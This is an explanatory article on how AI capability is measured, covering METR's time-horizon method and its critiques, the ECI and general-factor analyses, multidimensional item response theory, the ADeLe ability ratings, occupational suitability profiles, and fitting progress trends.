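This is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of human time in place of a benchmark's difficulty. Because METR gets difficulty from the human times, it only has to estimate *h* and the slope for each model. When the task length equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Rearranging the formula gives

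*80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1 ÷ slope)*

Suppose models A and B both have a 50% horizon of one hour, but A has a slope of 1 and B has a slope of 0.6.

| Human time | Model A (slope 1) | Model B (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 10 hours | 9% | 20% |

Models A and B have the same 50% horizon, but model A's 80% horizon is 15 minutes and model B's is 6 minutes. Model A is more reliable on short tasks, while model B is more likely to succeed on long ones. The 50% horizons alone would not show this difference.

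#### What the number means

A time horizon measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take people, not how long the AI can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% horizon of two hours describes average success across tasks of about that length, and success rates on individual tasks can vary widely. GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and found that it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

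METR doesn't count a set of short tasks as one long task. It would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could work on them in parallel. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the previous ones would understand.

Many employers would need success rates well above 80%, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon with this method. In a METR note on the limits of time horizons (2026), one of the original paper's main authors estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. Nearly all the tasks would also have to be free of errors. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

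### From the first version to near-saturation

The original version had 170 tasks. METR used it to estimate horizons for 33 models, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly to correct confusing instructions, faulty scoring or poor time estimates. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models.

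| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 50% horizon of GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
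| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, even though it measured mostly the same models. METR attributes this mainly to the new tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also changed its testing software, but that had little effect. A time horizon therefore depends on which tasks METR selects as well as on the model, much as an ECI depends on which benchmarks are selected.

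The selection matters most where there are few tasks. *how to game the metr plot*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range with only 14 of METR's original tasks. Their topics were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other data. This is a fair defence of the trend, but it doesn't make any one model's horizon more reliable.

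#### Running out of hard tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated test. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she expected it to exceed 100 hours.

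METR calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling its tasks at random and refitting the curve to each sample. Some samples contain very few of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, so the fitted curve can extend to very long times. As a result, the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

With so few hard tasks, results on easy ones can change the estimated horizon in unexpected ways. METR tried changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made METR's fitted curve shallower, which also raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

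Leaving out the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on four of them, which were machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR also found a mistake in its method that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and corrected it in March.

The 80% horizons are disputed too. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates them about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and METR's method doesn't model this. But when METR tried other curves, the 80% horizon mostly rose, as much as doubling for recent models. An 80% horizon is therefore a weaker basis for comparing models than a 50% horizon, although it sounds closer to what employers need.

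In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about earlier models.

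### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended work of the kind AI researchers do. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

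These two results fit the earlier measurements well. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February and doubling every 3.6 months gives about 46 hours in September, by which time GPT-6 Astra was out. That doubling time, about 110 days, is between the 131 days METR had found for models since 2023 and the 89 days for models since 2024. The agreement is reassuring because METR had changed its tasks, but the 12-hour estimate is so uncertain that it could have fitted many other trends.

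#### Tasks that need judgement

A computer can check the results of most tasks used to measure the time horizons. AI companies can use such tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for correct answers, so progress on them may be faster than on work that is hard to check. METR therefore also tested models on work that calls for judgement.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of AI models. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

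The models are improving at this work, however. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". But according to Faisal's summary, no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. The accounts are hard to reconcile, though a design could perhaps pass without being one that METR would use.

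Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is progress, but nobody can convert it into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

#### Whether a very long task is still one task

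Cotra doubts that human time will keep measuring the same thing as time horizons reach weeks. Debugging one failed test is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project that would take one person years nearly always consists of parts that different people can do. Many long software projects may therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

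If that were entirely true, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on software projects of any size, with some agents managing the work and others doing it. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people do better when they understand the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need from start to finish, which may reflect a project's difficulty better than the hours one person would spend on it alone.

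Agents have already done much longer projects than their measured horizons would suggest. By March 2026, they had written a web browser and a C compiler, each of which Cotra says would take a person weeks or months. Both projects had unusually precise specifications, so an AI's horizon depends partly on how clearly someone has described the work.

### How errors in the human times affect the results

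METR treats each human time as exact in its curve, but the times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. A task estimated at two hours could easily be a 40-minute task or a five-hour one.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis published on 29 November, carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling times. Doing so widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. But the doubling times changed by less than 10%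 in every version of the analysis.

The doubling times are stable because they depend on the ratio between horizons. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and a model released eight months later has a horizon of four hours. The horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is four months. If METR's contractors were slow and every task should have taken half as long, the horizons would be 30 minutes and two hours, and the doubling time would still be four months.

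Errors that affect only the long tasks are more serious. If the one-hour horizon was correct but the four-hour one should have been two hours, the horizon would have doubled only once, with a doubling time of eight months. This could be a problem, since METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent error in the estimates for long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

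ErnestScribbler could not test for one error of this kind and has asked METR for the data. METR may have given the harder tasks to its better contractors. If so, the hard tasks look shorter than they would if the same people had done every task, and the horizons of the best models have grown faster than METR's figures show.

#### Failed attempts and unlucky estimates

METR leaves out people's failed attempts because they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

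Random errors probably push the horizons of the best models the other way. The tasks with the longest times on METR's list are there partly because their times happen to be too high, so on average they are shorter than listed. METR estimates that correcting for this might lower the longest 50% horizons by about 30%, but it cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Combining its central estimate with ErnestScribbler's range would leave the horizons between 10% lower and 3% higher than METR reports. This calculation is rough because the two corrections may overlap, but it gives no reason to think that the published horizons are consistently too low or too high.

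#### Whether ten times longer is always the same step

METR's formula assumes that multiplying a task's length by ten always makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. The relationship was close to METR's assumption for most lengths, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

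Time horizons grew rapidly from less than 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and part of that growth may have come from crossing the flat stretch. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, because later models are above it. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and METR's method doesn't use release dates, so they can't have built such a trend into the results. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted held-back results better than METR's did, which suggests that the flat stretch is real, at least for these tasks.

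### Whether time measures difficulty outside software

METR applied its method to other fields and found exponential growth there too, but from very different starting points. Horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software. For computer tasks that require looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were bad at interpreting what was on it. A model with a two-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of one to three minutes for clicking through a website. A METR author also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

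These differences don't rule out using time as a scale within each field. It would be a bigger problem if longer tasks in a field weren't harder for AI, as was the case on the Remote Labor Index. Time can fail as a guide even in software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price should be a reasonable stand-in for an engineer's hours, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success. METR's author says he still doesn't know why.

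#### Workers' ratings of tasks from O*NET

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on office work. It covers more than 6,000 O*NET tasks that involve text and that a language model could plausibly help with. Experienced workers gave more than 60,000 evaluations of the AI's output. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025.

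METR's results for the same period look completely different. GPT-4o came out in the second quarter of 2024 and had a horizon of about 5 minutes, while GPT-5 came out in the third quarter of 2025 and had a horizon of 3 hours 34 minutes. With slopes between 0.6 and 1, as in the example above, METR's formula gives these chances of success on a 90-minute task:

| | METR's software tasks | Text tasks from O*NET |
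|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 5–15% (GPT-4o) | about 60% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 63–70% (GPT-5) | over 70% |

Mertens and colleagues distinguish between a crashing wave, where AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow set of tasks, and a rising tide, where it improves gradually at many tasks at once. They found little evidence of crashing waves. Their study and METR's found similar success rates in 2025, but anyone who judged AI's ability to do office work from METR's results in 2024 would have badly underestimated it. If success falls as tasks get longer, a 60% success rate at 90 minutes means that the 50% horizon for the O*NET tasks was already more than 90 minutes, at least 18 times GPT-4o's horizon on METR's tasks.

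Much of the gap probably comes from how each group chose and graded its tasks. METR's author says that benchmark developers, METR included, mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Success rates on such tasks are bound to rise steeply when models catch up. MIT FutureTech started from a list of existing work and kept the tasks that suited language models, so the models did fairly well from the beginning. The workers' standard may also have been lower than METR's. MIT FutureTech's study forecasts that models will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030 if recent trends continue, but only at "minimally sufficient quality". METR's tasks need many correct steps in a row, and a single mistake can cause a model to fail.

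The O*NET results make it unsafe to apply a time horizon measured on software to other work, even if the tasks take people equally long, but they don't refute METR's trend for software. An evaluator who wants to use human time as the scale for several occupations would need, in each one, to time people, fit a curve, and check that longer tasks are harder for AI.

### Critics of the tasks' realism

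METR's chart is widely used as evidence that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, but Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues against relying on it. In a later reply to readers, the critic also rejects METR's results from other fields as support for the trend, because annotators guessed many of the human times, the tasks are unrealistic in much the same ways, and AI companies train their models hard on all the benchmarks. Agreement between tests is weak evidence that the trend is real if they all have the same faults.

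METR accepts much of the criticism about realism, since its tasks are self-contained, have clear goals and allow automatic scoring. In the original paper, agents did worse on messier tasks. When METR later judged agents' output as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the agents did substantially worse. METR also says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

The people whose times METR uses are also unfamiliar with the project, unlike most workers. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An engineer who already knows the code might finish one of METR's two-hour tasks much sooner, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon if METR had timed people who knew the project.

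The METR author adds that doubling the horizon doesn't halve the work left for people. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take longer to fix. To find out how much time AI saves, an evaluator has to record how people spend their time while using it, including writing instructions, waiting and checking the output.

He still defends the slope of the long-run trend in software and research tasks, which he considers much more reliable than any single model's horizon. He gives a similar answer to the criticism about training. Developers can train a model on anything that a program can grade, so METR could avoid overestimating real-world performance only if its tasks were more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, and such tasks are hard to make.

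This defence works if models are worse at messy work by a constant factor, which would cancel out of the doubling time just as contractors' slowness does, but not if training on checkable tasks makes the gap grow. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, and that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results using ECI scores are already 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work.

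## Choosing between one score and a profile of abilities

The ECI and the time horizon each describe a model with one number. This makes sense only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others.

Benchmark scores tend to rise together. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks, which are 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

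Scores on tests of professional work also correlate with scores on academic tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the results of 96 model configurations on the same 12 tests from Artificial Analysis, counting each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. The correlation between pairs of tests averaged 0.79 and was never negative. GDPval and three other tests of professional or agentic work correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

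Principal component analysis (PCA) measures how well one number can summarise such results. It finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that captures the most variation between models. In Zhu's data, the first component explained 79.4% of the variation. On tests of human abilities, it typically explains 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Its scores came from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so the two results aren't independent.

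Part of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. GPT-2 would rank below Claude Opus 4.5 on almost any test, so including both makes two tests correlate more strongly than they would among current models alone. Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. This lowered the main factor's share of the tests' shared variation from 74.5% to about 60%. So even among models of the same age, those that are better at one thing are usually better at others.

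Krakauer found signs that this is changing. On four older benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. These groups were small, with eight and four models respectively. With four models, the first component has to explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 doesn't suggest that the general factor has broken up.

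### One ability or many improvements at once

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve many of them for every release because customers want models that can do many things.

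An index such as the ECI would look much the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for work that nobody has tested. In the deep world, a model with a high ECI would probably be good at an insurance task even if its developer had never thought about insurance. In the contingent world, it might be bad at the task until someone paid for the right training data. Broad progress in the contingent world would also depend on developers continuing to pay for improvements in every field.

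The evidence is mixed on whether AI models have a general ability that carries over to new tasks. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models are also nearly as good at rebuilding software in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that abilities do carry over. But developers spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general ability were enough. This spending could still make sense, though, if specialised practice improved general ability too.

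If there is an underlying ability, nobody knows what it is. Epoch AI suggests that it may be related to how long a model can reason coherently. The logarithm of the time horizon correlated strongly with the ECI before METR's test became saturated, but two measures that both rise with every new generation of models would correlate even without a shared cause. Krakauer points out that psychologists have the same problem with human intelligence. They agree that people's test scores correlate, but not on whether a single mental ability causes this.

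### Epoch AI's second dimension

Epoch AI also used PCA to look for variation in scores beyond the main dimension. It used the ECI's data for benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models. The first component explained about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight. Ho and colleagues report that the first two components together explain most of the variation.

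The second component had positive weights for The Agent Company, which simulates office work (0.42), and OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks (0.35). It had negative weights for questions about videos (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A model therefore ranks high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than its general capability would suggest.

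The five models that ranked highest on this dimension were all versions of Claude, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom. Epoch AI named the dimension "Claudiness" and considers it slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

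The evidence is slight because the second component was barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce. Filling gaps in the data from similar models may also have exaggerated the pattern, because the models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models. But Claude Fable 5.1 fits the same pattern, since it leads GPT-6 Astra in software engineering despite having a lower general ECI.

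#### Whether extra dimensions improve predictions

A factor can be too small to stand out from noise and still improve predictions. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting models' scores on it from the other 11. The usual statistical criteria supported only one factor, and the tests of professional work did not form a factor of their own. But three factors predicted scores on these tests better than one did.

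The extra factors reduced the error only slightly, by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average score gives an error of 1. They also improved predictions for the academic tests, so the tests of professional work don't seem to measure anything special. The single factor did better than several factors under a different family of prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data less well. Zhu left the other tests of professional work available when hiding GDPval, so the result doesn't show how well academic tests alone would predict GDPval.

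Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had far more data, with individual answers from over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They measured how well different sets of abilities predicted answers they had held back, using AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions from a single general ability scored 0.90. Adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised this to 0.95, the best result overall. But a more complicated description can also predict worse. Letting the separate abilities correlate, with no general ability, reduced the score to 0.73.

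These studies support using a general score as a first approximation and adding specific abilities where the data are good enough to estimate them.

### Why people don't fit on the same scale

A single scale works much less well when it includes people. Most people get nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, which are hard for many models. On GPQA Diamond, educated people without training in the subject score about 22%, slightly below chance, while the best model scores about 95%.

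The ECI's formula cannot fit both results with any choice of difficulties and slopes, because in it expected scores rise with capability on every benchmark. If a person is expected to beat a model on the puzzles, the person must have the higher capability and should therefore beat the model on science questions too. If people are put on the scale anyway, their position will depend mostly on how many puzzles and how many science questions the index includes.

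Multidimensional item response theory solves this problem by giving each test-taker several abilities. With two abilities, and leaving out the correction for guessing, the formula is

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ − difficulty)))*

The weights are how much each ability counts on a particular test. Suppose three tests all have a difficulty of 2. The first depends only on puzzle-solving (weight 1), the second only on scientific knowledge (weight 1), and the third on both (weight 0.5 each). These abilities are made up for illustration.

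| | Person | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle-solving ability | 4 | 2 |
| Scientific knowledge | 1 | 4 |
| Expected score on puzzles | 88% | 50% |
| Expected score on science questions | 27% | 88% |
| Expected score on the mixed test | 62% | 73% |

The person now does better on puzzles and the model does better on science. On the mixed test, the model's knowledge makes up for its weaker puzzle-solving. The formula assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, which isn't always realistic. For example, an accountant who can't read a balance sheet can't make up for it by spelling well.

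#### A version with four abilities

In September 2026, researchers outside Epoch AI extended the ECI to four abilities and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. They derived the abilities from the scores, then named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | Probably above average adults, below experts |
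| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question-answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unclear, because nobody has run these tests on recent models |

The four abilities predicted held-back scores much better than a single ability did. But the researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, too few to determine four abilities. Repeating the calculation produced different sets of abilities that fitted equally well.

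Getting a stable answer required two additional assumptions. One was that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. The other was that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, unless its scores indicate otherwise. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models still ranked below the average adult on fluid intelligence.

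The second assumption makes this version less suitable for measuring progress. If a new model has few scores, its estimated abilities partly reflect the assumption that it has improved. The ordinary ECI describes a model in less detail, but it does not assume improvement, so it gives better evidence of a trend.

### ADeLe: defining the abilities in advance

PCA and item response theory find abilities by looking at how models differ, so they can't find an ability that all the models share to the same degree. If every model reads English equally well, reading won't explain any of the differences between them, although a job may depend on it. The results can also change when researchers add new models or benchmarks. The ADeLe Team gives these reasons for choosing a list of abilities first and then measuring each one.

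Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels") in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The method has three steps.

1. **Rate the questions.** A language model rates how much each question demands on 18 dimensions, from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high). Eleven are cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it.
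2. **Measure the model's abilities.** For each dimension, the evaluator calculates how often the model succeeds at each level of demand and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.
3. **Predict success on new questions.** The evaluator rates a new question in the same way, and a statistical method trained on the model's earlier results predicts whether it will succeed.

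For example, in a classic psychology question, Anne secretly moves Sally's marble, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. The question may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with numbers. A model with an ability of 2 for understanding minds and 5 for numbers will probably fail, and the evaluator can trace the failure to its limited understanding of minds.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. The researchers then tested 15 models. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. To calculate this score, they used only questions on which no other demand was higher than the one for natural science, so that failures were less likely to have another cause.

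This ability should stay the same if the mix of questions changes. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. If an evaluator added many copies of the hardest questions, Llama's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level and its ability of 4.3 would not change. Testing other models would not affect the result either, whereas a new model can slightly shift every model's ECI.

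#### How good the predictions are

Zhou and colleagues used the same measure as Hardy and colleagues, on which guessing scores 0.5. ADeLe scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model they trained to predict success from the text of the questions also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings are therefore most useful for unfamiliar work, where evaluators most need predictions.

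Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the method, reports that the method's predictions for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure probably comes from the score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't the percentage of predictions that were right. The score for GPT-4o on new tasks was 0.85.

The profiles can also explain why benchmarks with similar names give different results. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on another because the second is more demanding. Zhou and colleagues found that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required several other abilities, so a low score may have little to do with logic.

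#### Weaknesses

The first version of ADeLe has no questions rated above 5, and several models from 2024 already had abilities above that level. For today's models, the method would have to extend its curves well beyond the data. The questions are all text-only and don't involve tools, and few require understanding other people or reasoning about physical space. An evaluator could learn little from them about how well an agent can check a 3D model or negotiate with a supplier.

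ADeLe's ability scores are not fully separate either. Suppose a question demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in chemistry. A model that is excellent at mathematics but has no ability in chemistry will fail, and the failure will lower its mathematics score. This is a particular problem for models with very uneven abilities, for which a profile is most useful.

ADeLe's dimension for how long a question takes people is similar to METR's time horizon. The ADeLe Team argues that time alone has limited predictive power and that adding the other dimensions improves predictions. Those dimensions may help explain why tasks of equal length differ so much in difficulty for AI, but the evidence comes from exam-style questions, not projects that take hours or days.

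### From abilities to occupations

An evaluator can use ability profiles to estimate how well a model suits a kind of work without testing it on every task. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, with support from the consulting firm Accenture. They measured models' abilities with existing benchmarks and asked workers which abilities their jobs require.

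The researchers started with 18 abilities and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate what each of 19,535 benchmark questions requires. The two models' ratings hardly agreed for attention and for remembering to do things later, so the researchers dropped both abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because the same questions tended to require several of them. If every question that requires planning also requires working memory, a model's results can't show which of the two it lacks.

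For the other half of the study, 410 employees in six kinds of job chose their five most important activities from a list of 18 adapted from O*NET, such as analysing data or building rapport. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. The average points became the weights in a suitability score:

*log suitability = weight₁ × log ability₁ + weight₂ × log ability₂ + …*

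Suppose model A has log abilities of 4 in language and 2 in planning, while model B has 3.5 and 3. For an activity that is 80% language and 20% planning, A scores 3.6 and B scores 3.4. If the weights are reversed, A scores 2.4 and B scores 3.1. Which model is better depends on the activity, and the evaluator can work out which one it is without testing either model on that activity.

Using profiles saves a lot of testing. Testing six models on 18 activities would take 108 separate evaluations. With profiles, the evaluator runs the benchmarks once for each model and surveys the workers once. Adding a model takes one more run of the benchmarks, and adding an occupation takes another survey.

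#### What the study found

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable of the six models for all 18 activities, and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The order of the models changed little from one activity to the next, because workers gave most of their points to the same few abilities, including planning, memory and language. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, for which the older GPT-4o mini moved up to third place. A single score would have worked almost as well as a profile of abilities for choosing between these six models.

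The weights may be too low for abilities that AI lacks. All six models were weak at object permanence, which includes keeping track of things that are out of sight. Workers rarely chose this ability, and Prunty and colleagues think this may be because people use it without noticing. Someone listing what a warehouse job requires is unlikely to mention knowing that a box still exists after the door closes. A model that lacks such a basic ability could therefore get a high suitability score for work it would fail at.

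The weights also don't specify how much of an ability the work requires. Language may be the most important ability for both answering routine emails and drafting treaties, but drafting treaties requires far more of it. The scores can therefore rank models for an activity, but they can't predict how likely a model is to succeed at it. The researchers suggest rating the demands of workplace tasks on the same scale as the benchmark questions, which would make such predictions possible.

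#### How well the predictions held up

Prunty and colleagues tested their method on 20 simulated models whose abilities they had set. The estimated profiles correlated with the true ones at 0.92, and the suitability scores ranked pairs of simulated models correctly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team has not yet compared its scores with how well models do at real work.

The simulation shows that the questions contain enough information to recover a profile if the method's assumptions are right. It doesn't test those assumptions, because the researchers used the same formula to simulate the answers and to analyse them. The evidence for ADeLe's assumptions is stronger because Zhou and colleagues predicted real models' answers, though only to benchmark questions. An evaluator could go further by using profiles to predict scores on an occupational test such as GDPval before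 running it.

### When one score is enough

One score is enough if every reasonable way of weighting the abilities gives the same answer. When Prunty and colleagues changed how far strong abilities could make up for weak ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro still came first for at least 17 of the 18 activities. An evaluator who only wants to know which of the six models is best doesn't need a profile. One score is also usually enough for tracking general progress, as long as the mix of tests stays much the same.

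If reasonable weights give different answers, the evaluator should publish a profile. For example, whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 is better depends on how much software engineering counts. Comparisons between AI and people nearly always need a profile, since people do better than AI on some tests and much worse on others.

An evaluator who wants to predict performance on untested work can compare a single score with a profile by hiding the results of one existing test, predicting them from each, and repeating this for the other tests. If the profile doesn't predict clearly better, the single score is the safer choice, because estimating each additional ability takes more data.

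## Measuring the rate of progress and testing for a change in it

An evaluator who has put several years of models on one scale can plot each model's score against its release date. Many of these models are small, cheap ones that nobody expected to be the best, so evaluators usually keep only the models that set a record when they came out. They then fit a straight line through these frontier models:

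*capability = start + slope × time*

The slope is the rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is 13 to 16 ECI points a year, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet the conversion uses. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ECI of 150, and GPT-6 Astra had an ECI of 166 in September 2026, so frontier capability kept rising at about that pace for another year.

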